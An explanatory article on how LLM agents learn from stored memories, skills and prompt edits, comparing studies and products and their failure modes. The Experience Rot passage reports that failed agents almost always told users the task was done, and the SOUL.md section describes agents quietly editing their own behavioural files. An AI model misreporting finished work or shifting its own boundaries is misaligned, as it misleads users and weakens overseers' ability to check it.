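| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47 | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All 191 | 89.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 39.9% |
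| gpt-oss-120b | 24 | 53.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 29 | 55.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | All 199 | 51.2% |

The set of twelve came from the team's first attempt at consolidation, when they asked the model for a small number of highly relevant rules. The rules read well, but they gained only 2.9 points, compared with 9.5 for the full set. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that most of the value lies in situational lessons that occurred once, which a summariser drops because they did not recur.

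The evidence for this is a bit weaker than the main comparison suggests. The twelve rules were a different text, so they may have been worse for reasons other than length. It is cleaner to compare the full set with the 47 guidelines that had a support of at least two, because the two sets differ only in the 144 lessons seen once. The gap between them is six tasks, just above the five or so that the team treats as noise between runs. But a second experiment also favored the full set. In IBM's assistant CUGA, running on GLM-5.3-Flash, the 29 best-supported guidelines raised task completion from 87.8% to 88.4%, and all 164 raised it to 93.2%.

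The weak model did better with about 29 guidelines than with the full set, scoring 55.4%. The smaller set combined a core of well-supported guidelines with others chosen because they came from similar tasks. The team picked this configuration by looking at test results, so the score is probably slightly too high, and the advantage over the full set is only seven tasks. Still, any memory was a large improvement over none. Two other models gained almost nothing. GLM-5 scored 87.5% with or without its guidelines, and Gemma-4-31B improved by about a point.

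A team therefore can't set the amount of memory just once, since the right amount may change when it switches models. Jayaram and colleagues stress that a weak model overloaded with memory performs worse without producing an error.

Memory also costs money on every run because the system resends the guidelines at each step. The full set increased DeepSeek's token use by 78% per task, while the 47 better-supported guidelines increased it by 27%. When the IBM team ran ACE on the same model, ACE and IBM's system gave similar gains over their own baselines (8.4 and 9.5 points), but ACE used 634,000 tokens per task and IBM's used 263,000.

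Selecting guidelines also depends on metadata that is easy to lose. In an early product version, the merging step rebuilt each guideline's metadata from a fixed list of fields that omitted the support count. The guidelines still looked fine, but later steps couldn't rank them by support.

### A popular rule that was wrong

AppWorld's interfaces return results one page at a time. One well-supported guideline was that the agent should read long lists by requesting pages until one contains fewer items than the page limit.

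Suppose a user has twelve songs and the interface returns five per page. An agent that knows the limit is five will stop after the third page, which has only two songs. IBM's agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was five, so after receiving a full first page of five items, it concluded that it had reached the end. In this example, it would miss the other seven songs.

This made the agent fail a task it had passed without any memory. The team fixed the guideline by hand: under the new version, the agent should set the page limit explicitly and continue until a page comes back empty. The agent then passed the task again.

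The original rule had high support because many runs had produced it. It may well have been accurate in those runs if the agent happened to know the limit, since the missing condition mattered only when the agent didn't know it. The runs were also not fully independent evidence, because one model wrote all the lessons and could easily leave out the same condition every time. The refund note that left out the two-hour condition had the same fault.

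ACE's counters probably wouldn't have caught this. An agent that stops after the first page treats the task as finished, so nothing prompts it to mark the guideline as harmful. A person or an external check has to detect that seven songs are missing.

### How errors get copied

A wrong lesson in memory can also affect later runs. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tested this on AgentDriver, a driving agent that looks up similar past cases. The agent performed well with a fixed memory of correct examples. After the experimenters added noise to that memory, performance dropped rapidly within 500 executions, even though the agent wasn't adding anything new. If an agent also stores its own runs, the mistakes it copies from memory can be saved as examples for later runs.

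Deleting the bad lesson may not be enough. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle they call error reproduction, in which a faulty rule influences a run, the system stores the trace, and a model later reads the trace and writes the rule again. If IBM's team had deleted the pagination rule but kept the traces in which the agent stopped after one page, a later extraction could have produced the rule again.

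Their proposed fix is to keep only traces and outcomes. For each new task, the system retrieves similar traces, decides whether to write temporary guidance from them, and throws the guidance away afterwards. They tested this on three benchmarks with three models, updating the memory over ten rounds. Averaged over the nine combinations, success on held-out tasks was:

- 40.6% with no memory
- 49.0% with stored rules and summaries
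- 49.3% with stored rules and stored traces together
- 53.5% with stored traces alone
- 59.9% with temporary guidance.

It's unclear how much of the last figure comes from discarding the guidance, because the system also learns which kind of guidance suits which task, and that could help even if it kept the guidance. The comparison between traces and rules is easier to interpret, and traces did better in seven of the nine combinations. Wang and colleagues found that faulty rules tend to follow earlier faulty rules, which fits their account of error reproduction but doesn't establish that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

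This appears to conflict with IBM's results, where stored rules helped a lot. One likely reason is that IBM's team extracted its guidelines once, from a fixed batch of runs, while Wang and colleagues kept updating theirs.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tests the effect of repeated consolidation on 33 tasks that a model could already solve without memory. The model's average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% with a memory that a model had consolidated once, and 38.5% after ten rounds of consolidation. Choosing tasks that the model could already solve makes memory look worse than it is, because accuracy had more room to fall than to rise, but that can't explain the decline between the first round and the tenth. On another benchmark, the memory helped at first, peaked after about 20 updates, and then got worse. Updates that mixed several kinds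 of task, as a busy support agent's would, did more damage because the model merged lessons that didn't belong together.

These errors were all present from the start. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied experience that was right when the agent acquired it but became wrong later. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For instance, priority 1 was the highest in one version of the task list and the lowest in the other. After an agent completed one task successfully, the service changed without notice, and the agent received a second task of the same kind. The new version accepted requests in the old form without an error, as some real services do.

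When the documentation gave the range of a value but not its meaning, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time. Agents with up-to-date experience always succeeded, while agents with out-of-date experience did worse than those with none, succeeding 23% of the time.

Better documentation helped inexperienced agents much more than experienced ones. When the documentation was complete, inexperienced agents succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, but agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in only 26–49%. In one run, the agent could see a tool definition that named a field "guests", but it still wrote "attendees" because that had worked before, so the calendar stored a meeting with no participants. At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before acting, whether or not their experience was still valid.

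Most of the six models were small or fast, so the strongest current models might check more often. The effect appeared in every form of memory the team tried, including notes, retrieved records and skills, and it grew with the number of earlier tasks.

This is particularly bad for a learning loop because the agents didn't notice. With complete documentation, 347 of 348 failed runs ended with the agent telling the user that the task was done. A system that trusted those reports and extracted lessons from them would store the outdated call again, with a recent date.

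Telling the agent that the service had changed barely helped. Reading back the stored result after each write worked, but more than doubled the number of model calls. A simpler approach was to include a single checking step in a history that Xu and colleagues wrote for the agent. This removed most of the damage, because the agent copied the check along with the call. It might therefore be worth storing lessons in the form "create the event, then read it back", though the study didn't test this with lessons that an agent had extracted for itself.

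### Tidying up between sessions

Memories that agents write as they work become repetitive and contradictory. Anthropic addresses this with a feature called dreaming, which it announced at a developer conference in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic's documentation, *Dreams*, describes a job in which a Claude model reads an existing memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions, then writes a new store, merging duplicates, adding new insights and replacing contradicted entries with the latest value. The job usually takes minutes to tens of minutes.

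Dreaming leaves the original store unchanged. A developer can read the new one, edit individual memories, and then either attach it to future sessions or discard it. This makes dreaming much safer than the full rewriting that led to context collapse, since the 18,282-token original would still exist alongside the 122-token rewrite. But this only helps if someone checks the new store. Anthropic's own sample code attaches it to a session as soon as the job finishes, so a developer who copies that pattern is making a direct update, with the original store as a backup.

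The documentation doesn't describe a step that runs the agent with the new store and compares the results. Anthropic's launch post reports that task completion rose about sixfold in the legal AI company Harvey's own tests. Anthropic doesn't describe the tasks or give the starting rate, which must have been low for a sixfold rise to be possible.

Preferring the latest value is a sensible default for things that change, such as a customer's address or a programmer's preferred style of commit message. In the refund case, if the older memory correctly mentions the $5 fee and three agents promised free cancellation in last night's sessions, this default could replace the correct policy with the agents' mistake.

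OpenClaw's nightly job for promoting notes uses a more mechanical test. An earlier version of its documentation weights a note's score as 30% relevance (how well the note matched the searches that retrieved it), 24% frequency, 15% variety of queries, 15% recency, 10% recurrence over several days, and 6% richness of concepts. A wrong rule that often comes up in searches, like IBM's, would score very well.

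The same documentation describes an experimental trial in which an agent answers a question with and without a candidate memory and reports which answer is better. This would test whether the memory improves the agent's answers, but the trial existed only in OpenClaw's quality-assurance suite and did not affect which memories the nightly job promoted.

### Agents that edit their own instructions

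Personal agents like OpenClaw also edit the files that guide their behavior. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* counts seven such files, on topics such as identity, tools, the user and long-term memory, plus a folder of daily notes. OpenClaw updates all of them on its own. Chase uses one of them, SOUL.md, as his main example of how an agent learns by changing its own configuration.

SOUL.md contains the agent's personality. OpenClaw advises users to keep the file short and to cover tone, opinions, humour and boundaries. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, which describes a research group's own deployment, the agent reads the file at the start of every session.

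This makes a bad edit to SOUL.md more serious than a bad note. The system retrieves an ordinary note only when it seems relevant, so an error in a note about receipts affects expense claims, while a sentence in SOUL.md affects everything the agent does. A bad edit can also be hard to spot, because there's no test for whether an agent has become slightly too blunt or a little less careful about its boundaries. However, a personal agent usually has one user, who talks to it daily and can open the file and change it. That's a reasonable safeguard for tone but a much weaker one for boundaries, since the user may not find out that a boundary has moved until the agent crosses the old one.

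### Whether to leave the loop unattended

The best argument for direct writing is that it keeps rare lessons. Chen and colleagues wait for several distinct cases before they change their sports agent. A similar rule at IBM would have removed the 144 guidelines seen only once, and probably some of the benefit. IBM had earlier announced such a filter in ALTK Evolve, but the later study kept everything by default.

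Direct writing is also quick and uses few tokens. Zhang and colleagues compared ACE on AppWorld with GEPA, a prompt optimiser that tests its candidates on a separate validation set. GEPA used 204 million input tokens, 139 million of them on validation, while ACE used 39 million in total. ACE also scored higher, so skipping validation did not visibly hurt its performance in this comparison.

Jayaram and colleagues nevertheless say that they "would not run an unattended memory loop" without a signal of correctness or recency, which their system lacks. Their warning carries some weight because the team sells the technology and had just measured large gains from it. The gains don't contradict the warning, because they came from a frozen memory. They show how much a fixed batch of lessons helps, not whether an agent can safely keep adding to it for a year.

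ACE and Tablan and colleagues' agent did improve while continuously updating their memories, but both had good feedback, from code that ran or failed in one case and from the benchmark's evaluator in the other. The losses came where feedback was poor, as on FiNER, or where a model repeatedly consolidated its own summaries. On this evidence, unattended writing seems reasonable when each run produces a trustworthy outcome, and risky when the agent's own report is the only outcome available. (This leaves aside memories that an attacker plants on purpose.)

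"Correctness or recency" also combines two signals that solve different problems. A recency signal would help with a renamed calendar field, provided the system counts from the last confirmed success rather than the last use. It would not have helped with the pagination rule, because that rule was never out of date.

A correctness signal is hard to build. The obvious method is to compare runs with and without a guideline, but an agent that receives all 191 guidelines every time has no runs without them. The system could withhold each guideline from a random share of runs, which might work for common rules like the one about pages. But a rule that matters in one run out of a thousand would take a very long time to evaluate, and direct writing is supposed to be good at keeping such rules.

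An alternative is to test a change when the agent writes it. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own skills after a failure. Before keeping a new version, the system invents a test case, runs the updated skill on it and has a judge score the result. If the test fails, the system restores the old version. The test is only partly independent, since the same system writes both the change and the test case. The agent also keeps a separate memory of general tips, which it adds to after each failure without any test.

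## Skills compiled from traces and kept as versions

Memento-Skills can undo a bad edit because each of its skills is stored separately. A team can review a skill, store it as a version and withdraw it without touching the rest of the agent, which is harder to do with one line in a shared memory of several hundred lines. In November 2026, Zep and Microsoft each described a service that writes skills from production traces and keeps every version. The main difference is that Zep's service puts a new skill into use automatically unless the customer asks for a review, while in Microsoft's a developer always decides.

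### The Agent Skills format

Both services write their skills in Agent Skills, a format that Anthropic introduced in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published as an open standard two months later. A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains a name and a short description, followed by instructions. The folder can also hold scripts and reference material. The agent at first sees only the names and descriptions, and it reads the full instructions when a task seems to need them. This arrangement, called progressive disclosure, lets an agent have many skills available without loading all of their text on every run.

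According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), more than 70 agent platforms support the format, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, and people have published a million skills. Anthropic handed the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in October 2026. The specification had no version number at that point, as KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) notes, but Anthropic has proposed numbered releases.

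The format covers how to package and load a skill, but not how to learn one from runs or check that it is right. In most deployments, a person writes each skill by hand. A plain SKILL.md file also can't carry access rights, links to evidence or a record of use. Chalef and colleagues therefore store each of Zep's skills as a structured record and generate the file from it. The record has separate fields for when to use the skill, when not to, the steps, what the agent should observe after each step, and when to stop. A reviewer sees the evidence beside the fields, while the agent gets a file without citations.

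### How Zep turns a trace into a candidate

A lesson passes through five stages in Zep's service:

1. Capture. The harness records an attempt as a trace, with its outcome and the strength of the evidence for that outcome.
2. Compile. A model in the role of Reflector reads traces of one kind of task and proposes changes to the skills for it.
3. Curate. A model in the role of Curator checks the proposals against the evidence and the existing skills.
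4. Admit. Automatic checks, and a person if the customer wants one, decide whether the new version becomes active.
5. Serve. Agents search the active skills, read the ones they choose, and record how the task went.

The compiler works from both raw traces and summaries of them. A model first summarizes each trace and must cite the events behind every claim. Ordinary code then deletes any claim it can't match to an event. The compiler uses the summaries to find relevant attempts, but never as evidence.

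The Reflector can add a skill, patch one, merge several, report a conflict, or change nothing. A patch changes only the fields that new evidence supports, for the same reason ACE avoids rewriting its notes in full. Each proposed claim must cite events. A failed attempt can support a warning but not a step in the procedure. The Reflector also replaces names and identifiers from the original run with placeholders, and a scanner rejects proposals that still contain personal data or instructions that came from a tool's output.

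The Curator then marks each claim as supported or unsupported, and an unsupported claim blocks only the change it belongs to. Chalef and colleagues argue for splitting the work because checking a claim is a narrower job than writing a procedure, and because separate verdicts leave a record for auditors. The two roles can use the same model, so the check may be less independent than the division of labour suggests.

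Zep couldn't build a skill from the mistaken refund, because only independently verified successes can support a new one. It could build a refund skill only after an agent charged the fee correctly and somebody confirmed it. Suppose the trace of that run shows the agent deducting $5 but doesn't show the policy. The claim "deduct $5 from the refund" would then have a valid citation, and a careful Curator could mark it as supported, even though it leaves out the two-hour condition. Citations for every field make invented steps much less likely, but they can't supply a condition that the trace doesn't contain.

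### Going live without a reviewer

The Curator returns related changes as a group, and Zep admits the whole group or none of it. For example, one run might patch the cancellation skill and also record that an older returns skill contradicts it. Admitting only the patch would leave agents with two active skills that contradict each other. Admitting the whole group removes the older skill from search until someone resolves the conflict.

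Every admitted change creates a version that nobody can edit afterwards. Restoring an old version creates another new one, so the history stays complete.

By default, Zep admits any candidate that passes the automatic checks, so that a procedure can help on the next run. A customer can switch to manual approval, or require it only for certain kinds of task or for skills that use certain tools. A shop could, for example, require it for any skill that uses its refund tool. Zep accepts this approval only from an authenticated human, so software can't give it on a person's behalf.

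The service will also admit a skill that rests on a single success. Chalef and colleagues argue that some procedures run so rarely that the first verified success may be the only evidence for a long time. IBM's results make this a reasonable worry, since three quarters of the guidelines in its best-performing memory came from one lesson each. The danger is that the procedure works only for the case it came from, and Zep limits it in three ways:

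- The skill can't keep any identifiers from its source, and it can't claim to apply beyond the tools and environments in the evidence.
- It starts with a low rank in search.
- When later successes support a compatible procedure, the Curator can patch the skill or merge it with them.

None of these measures tests whether the skill helps. Zep never runs a candidate skill, because it would need a sandbox and the credentials for each customer's tools. By default, it checks the evidence for a skill before use and the skill's effect only afterwards. A customer can require an evaluation, run it in its own environment and send Zep the result. If the evaluation fails, Zep rejects the whole group. SkillOpt, Yang and colleagues' method from Microsoft, always requires a test and accepts an edit only if the agent scores better with it on a held-out set, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's SkillOpt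 boosts GPT-5.5 by using nothing but a trained Markdown file*.

### Two numbers for a skill in use

Zep measures a skill's effect by counting trials, which are runs where the agent used the skill and an independent verifier confirmed success or failure. It calculates two values from these trials.

The first is the trust value, which is the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for the skill's success rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate a proportion from few observations. With a success rate $\hat p$ over $t$ trials and $z = 1.96$, its lower end is

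$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2t} - z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{t} + \dfrac{z^2}{4t^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{t}}.$$

This measure is cautious. Eight successes in eight trials give a trust value of only 0.68, and a skill needs 35 straight successes to reach 0.90. Zep calls a skill provisional when one attempt supports it, corroborated when two or more do, and established when the trust value passes a threshold.

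The second value is the search weight:

$$w = \frac{k\cdot\dfrac{n}{n+1} + s}{k+t}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of supporting attempts (an attempt and its retries count as one), $s$ is the number of successful trials out of $t$, and $k$ sets how many trials the starting estimate is worth. Chalef and colleagues don't publish a value for $k$. Taking $k = 4$ as an illustration, a skill with one supporting attempt would develop like this:

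| History of the skill | Search weight | Trust value |
|---|---|---|
| No trials yet | 0.50 | none |
| Three successes | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Three successes, then a failure | 0.625 | 0.30 |
| Eight successes, no failures | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Search multiplies a skill's weight by a score for how well its description matches the task. A skill with three supporting attempts starts at a weight of 0.75, so the new skill, at 0.50, would need a match score 1.5 times as high to rank equally.

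A skill's weight changes only when someone verifies outcomes. In a shop that checks few of its refunds, a bad skill could stay near its starting weight for months. Even after many recorded failures, it could rank first in a search if no other skill matched the task.

The trials can also credit a skill for a success it didn't cause, because an agent that follows a useless skill for an easy task will usually succeed anyway. Chalef and colleagues accept this, and say that only a controlled evaluation can estimate how much a skill helps.

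### Leaving the decision to a developer

Microsoft's Skill Optimization can learn from the failures that Zep would set aside. Komma and colleagues designed it to look for recurring mistakes, answers that barely passed, and behaviours worth keeping. A week of wrong refunds is enough to produce a lesson if the labelling step labels them as wrong.

The system checks each lesson's quotes against the trace and deletes any it can't find. It then drops lessons with no quotes left, on the assumption that a wrong lesson is worse than a missing one. IBM's study favoured the opposite trade-off. A real quote can also support a bad habit, as "cancellation is free" would have done if the labelling step had marked the refund run as acceptable.

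The system learns what separates good answers from bad by comparing each trace with others from the same batch that had the opposite outcome. Two attempts at the same request would make a better comparison, but production agents rarely receive the same request twice. Because the requests differ, the system tells the model to concentrate on how each answer was put together. Komma and colleagues say this works best when an answer has the right content in the wrong form, such as a missing field or steps in the wrong order. The refund mistake is a wrong amount, so it's probably one of the harder cases for this technique.

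A planner then looks at all the lessons alongside the agent's existing skills and chooses the smallest change that would fix the pattern. Every candidate goes through quality checks and a security scan, and comes with a reason for each change. Testing on unseen traces is optional, but a developer must decide whether to accept the candidate. Melnyk and Dai's tool at Google also proposes fixes for a developer to approve.

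(Microsoft Foundry, the platform that offers Skill Optimization, also has a more general agent optimiser, which ranks possible changes to instructions, skills and the choice of model. It was still in preview in November 2026, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026).)

A developer's approval gives protection only to the extent that the developer can tell a good skill from a bad one. Yan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLens*, interviewed five people who build or maintain skills and found that they struggle with this. One described changing a routing rule to fix a single case, then having to check whether cases that used to work were now routed differently. The evidence is scattered across the old and new text, the traces and the test results, and a change in the score may just be variation between runs.

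Microsoft's written reasons should help a reviewer because they point to the traces behind each lesson, but they may also make a bad skill more persuasive. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations led people to accept an AI's recommendation even when it was wrong. Five interviews are too few to show how often reviewers make this mistake, but they suggest that a reviewer needs to see which cases improved and which got worse, not only the new text.

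### What the two companies measured

Chalef and colleagues tested Zep's compiler with a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the teacher. Opus attempted every task in three benchmarks, and the benchmarks' own checkers verified the results. Zep then compiled skills from the successful attempts and admitted them automatically. Three weaker models (GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) attempted the same tasks with and without the skills, each at two or three levels of reasoning effort.

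| Benchmark | Tasks | Pass rate without skills | Pass rate with skills | Gain in points | Teacher's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench banking (customer support) | 97 | 13.1–46.4% | 21.6–52.8% | 5.2–15.5 | 57.2% |
| AppWorld (simulated apps) | 147 | 68.5–92.7% | 87.3–98.0% | 4.5–18.8 | 97.3% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (office operations) | 625 | 27.7–49.9% | 37.9–58.3% | 8.4–11.4 | 52.8% |

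The skills helped in all 26 combinations of model, effort and benchmark, although only four of the eight banking comparisons remain significant after correction for multiple tests. The skills also made the agents more reliable. In seven of eight combinations, the agents solved more banking tasks on all four attempts. Tablan and colleagues saw no such improvement with Mistral, but these agents had the skills from the start.

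The most obvious use for this is to save money, since a company could pay an expensive model to solve a task once and then let a cheaper one repeat it. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, all three cheaper models did better at low effort with skills than at maximum effort without them. On the banking tasks, only one of them did. Skills cut the tokens per solved task by 7–45% in banking, where conversations are long, but raised them in seven of nine combinations on AppWorld. The AppWorld test harness listed all 62 skills in every model call, which the production service wouldn't do.

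The main limit is that the weaker models repeated tasks the teacher had attempted, and most of the gain came from tasks the teacher could solve. In banking, the gain was 17.0 points on the 40 tasks the teacher always passed and 0.6 on the 30 it never passed. The split was less sharp on EnterpriseOps-Gym, where the gains were 11.0 to 18.2 points on tasks the teacher passed and 2.0 to 5.6 on tasks it failed.

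AppWorld allows a closer look because each scenario has three variants with different values. On 96 tasks, a skill cited the teacher's trace from that exact task, and the gains were 5.9 to 22.2 points. Another 48 tasks had a skill for their scenario, but no skill cited their own trace. Their results ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 2.1, apart from one combination that gained 9.0. Some of these tasks may have had little room for improvement, but the pattern is also what we'd see if the skills mostly recorded details of particular tasks instead of the general procedures the system is supposed to learn. The banking skills do include some such details, namely the names of hidden tools, each with a number that an agent can't guess. The experiment doesn't separate the value of these names from the value of the procedures.

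Two other experiments test transfer more directly. In one, an earlier run on EnterpriseOps-Gym, Zep compiled skills from some tasks and tested them on 152 others. Four combinations of model and effort gained 3.9 to 5.3 points, and the other combinations showed no clear effect.

The other test used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. A small model, Qwen3-8B, learned skills from its own practice games and then played 134 games in rooms it hadn't seen. Its success rate rose from 42.8% to 75.4%, with the biggest gain on heating tasks, from 4% to 65%. But the prompt contained only one worked example, which showed how to put an object somewhere, not how to heat one. When the experimenters gave each game an example of its own type, the model scored 74.6% without any skills, and skills added another 8.2 points. The skills did transfer to new games, but a better example in the prompt could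 also have produced most of the original gain.

Skills can also do harm. In each EnterpriseOps-Gym combination, adding them won 73 to 94 tasks but lost 14 to 32. Chalef and colleagues traced one loss on AppWorld to a scenario with two variants, one about songs that were "liked and downloaded" and the other about songs that were "liked or downloaded". The compiler kept only one of the two rules. The checks missed this because they compare claims with evidence, and each rule had good evidence from its own task.

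Komma and colleagues report that Skill Optimization improved agents by 9.2 points on average and by up to 19.9 on questions the agents had never seen. Unseen questions are a more demanding test than Zep's repeated tasks. However, the benchmarks are internal to Microsoft, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

For teams with no evaluator, the system generates its own rubric. In 31 of 35 runs, the rubric correctly indicated whether the candidate was an improvement. That's useful, but a team relying on the rubric alone would have been misled in the other four runs, with no way of knowing which they were. The significance of the result also depends on how many of the 35 candidates were improvements. If 30 were, a rubric that approved every candidate would have done almost as well.

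Both sets of figures come from companies that sell the service, and neither isolates the effect of the checks. Zep compared agents that had skills admitted by the checks with agents that had no skills. It did not test agents with skills that had skipped the Curator or the evidence rules, so the results don't show what either contributes. The search weight played no part in the three main benchmarks, which gave agents a list of skills instead of a search and froze the skills before the test. The benchmark checkers also supplied far more reliable verdicts than most companies have, so the design's handling of less reliable verdicts went largely untested.

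### Tests by other researchers

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to find their own skills. The study collected 34,198 real skills from public repositories and used 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that comes with hand-written skills for each task. The hand-written skills fit their tasks closely. For a task about identifying flooding days, they name the data service to call, give the address of the flood thresholds and include code for counting the days.

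| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written for the task, with an instruction to load them | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Hand-written for the task, agent decides whether to load them | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Best matches from the public collection only | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

With general-purpose skills, Claude still scored 3.0 points higher than with no skills, while the other two models scored slightly lower. Problems had appeared well before that stage. Claude scored 43.5% when the hand-written skills were mixed with a few irrelevant ones, and 40.1% when it had to search the whole collection for them. Even when only the right skills were available, it loaded all of them in just 49% of runs.

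Zep's agents did much better at this last step, opening at least one skill in 93–100% of runs. They were newer models. On two of the benchmarks they chose among 31 to 62 skills, and on the third they chose among the skills for one kind of task. A service that builds skills from a single agent's traces also avoids the worst of the mismatch, because the skills at least concern that agent's work.

Search could become a problem as such a library grows. Zep uses keyword search rather than semantic search, which matches by meaning, and hasn't compared the two. When Liu, Ji and colleagues let Claude search repeatedly, the top five results included 26.6% of the right skills with keyword search and 63.1% with semantic search. Their pool was hundreds of times larger than a typical Zep library and had no filters for task or tool, so the gap would probably be smaller for Zep.

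They partly remedied this by having the agent adapt the skills it found to the task before starting work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with no hand-written skills, searching for skills and adapting them raised Claude's score from 57.7% to 65.5%.

SkillsBench compared hand-written skills with skills that models wrote for themselves. According to its abstract, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Read This Before You Write Another Agent Skill*, hand-written skills raised the pass rate by 16.2 points on average but lowered it on 16 of 84 tasks. Self-written skills gave no benefit on average, which is a reason not to ask a model to write down what it thinks it knows. This result counts less against Zep's and Microsoft's compilers because they start from traces of what happened, and the abstract mentions no such evidence behind the self-written skills.

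In *SkillsVote*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the checks themselves. Several of them work at MemTensor, a Shanghai company, so they too were testing their own system. SkillsVote splits each run into subtasks and attributes each result to a skill, the agent's own exploration, or something in the environment. Only a successful subtask in which the agent discovered something reusable can change the skill library. If an agent succeeds while ignoring a skill it had opened, the skill gets no credit.

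They compared this with two simpler systems that also learned as they worked through the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. One, skill-creator, turns completed runs into skills without analyzing what caused the result. The other, ReasoningBank, stores broader lessons from runs.

| Model | No skills | SkillsVote | skill-creator | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 53.7% | 53.7% | 52.1% |
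| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.7% | 52.8% | 47.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 80.7% | 78.8% | 77.7% |

SkillsVote never fell below the baseline, while each of the other systems fell below it with two of the three models. This suggests that the checks mainly prevent losses and add little to the gains. But the differences are small, and SkillsVote also selects skills before each task, so we can't credit the checks with all of its advantage. The overall scores also don't show some losses. With GPT-5.2, SkillsVote gained 8.0 points on medium tasks but lost 6.7 on hard ones.

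Its best results came from a library that it built beforehand from runs on a different set of command-line tasks and then froze. That library raised scores by 7.8 points for GPT-5.2, 5.8 for GPT-5.4 mini and 1.4 for GPT-5.5. A frozen collection of 10,000 public skills, which the team had selected for quality, raised the two weaker models' scores by about 4 points each but lowered GPT-5.5's by 1.7.

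## Prompt and workflow edits tested before release

A new line in the system prompt, unlike a skill, affects every run. Chen and colleagues let software write such lines for their sports agent, but the software must test each edit against the current version before release. It edits only prompts and skills, and they leave workflow and code changes for future work.

### One round of the sports agent's loop

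The system usually works on one day's traces at a time, and each batch can produce at most one new version of the agent. A round has seven steps:

1. The system splits the day's cases into a training set and a held-out set. It diagnoses failures and drafts edits from the training set alone, so an edit can't pass just by fitting the cases it came from.
2. Each diagnosed failure produces a proposed repair, which waits until enough distinct cases support it. This stops the agent from reacting to one odd case. A repair can gather support over several days, and it expires if it waits too long.
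3. A model turns each supported repair into one small edit to one part of the agent. An edit to the system prompt must state a principle that applies across tasks, which prevents a local fix from becoming a global rule.
4. A separate model audits the edit without running it. It looks for hard-coded answers, rules that go further than the evidence, and contradictions.
5. The system runs the old and the edited agent on the same questions. The edit has to help with its target without harming other tasks. If it fails, the system can revise it a limited number of times.
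6. The system combines the surviving edits and replays the result on the whole held-out set, because edits that help separately may conflict. If the combination doesn't beat the current version by more than the noise in the scores, the agent stays as it was.
7. The system merges redundant rules and retires harmful ones, then checks that the score hasn't fallen too far. Without this step, the prompt would keep growing.

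Each edit also includes a list of behaviours to preserve, which the system takes from runs that went well. A model given only failed runs cannot identify which parts of the old prompt were helping.

The last two steps apply the same margin in opposite directions. If $s(H)$ is the average score of a version on the held-out set and $\epsilon$ is the noise threshold, the combined edits must satisfy

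$$s(H_{\text{new}}) > s(H_{\text{old}}) + \epsilon,$$

while the shortened version needs only

$$s(H_{\text{short}}) \ge s(H_{\text{new}}) - \epsilon.$$

Chen and colleagues chose the looser standard for clean-up because removing a redundant rule shouldn't change the score much, so almost no clean-up would pass if it had to raise the score. However, the small losses this standard permits can add up over many rounds. The system also makes long-unused rules dormant instead of deleting them, since guidance on the basketball draft, for example, might matter for only a few weeks a year.

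### A rule about missing evidence

The sports agent's original system prompt let it answer without looking anything up if it believed it already knew the answer. Three failures showed the problem:

- Asked to compare the basketball players Yang Hansen and Yao Ming, the agent added statistics about Yao that it hadn't retrieved.
- Asked about James Harden's visit to China in 2026, it first said that there was no public information, then stated that he hadn't travelled with the team.
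- In an answer about defending against Luka Dončić and DeMar DeRozan, it named specific defenders without support from any tool.

The system grouped these problems under one cause, whereas a person fixing them one at a time might have written three separate patches. Because that cause appeared in several kinds of question, the system proposed an edit to the system prompt. The new text tells the agent to retrieve evidence before answering a factual question, support its claims with current tool results, and say when the evidence doesn't cover something. If the evidence covers only part of the question, the agent answers that part and states what is missing.

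The agent already had instructions to be concise, which could have led it to drop these disclosures, so the edit specifies that a disclosure counts as part of the answer. The edit contains no facts about any player. For the Harden question, the agent should now say that the evidence doesn't show whether he travelled with the team.

On held-out questions, the agent's score rose from 65.31 to 71.10, and the system accepted the edit.

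A second experiment started from a prompt that already had this rule. A user asked about Stephen Curry's three-point shooting over his career, and the agent retrieved only his regular-season statistics. The answer followed the rule because every number had support, but it was incomplete by the evaluator's standard. This time the system edited one skill, telling the agent to also fetch playoff figures when someone asks about an overall career. The score on the relevant held-out questions rose by 9.29 points. The two gains come from different experiments and questions, so they don't show which kind of edit works better.

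### What the sports agent gained

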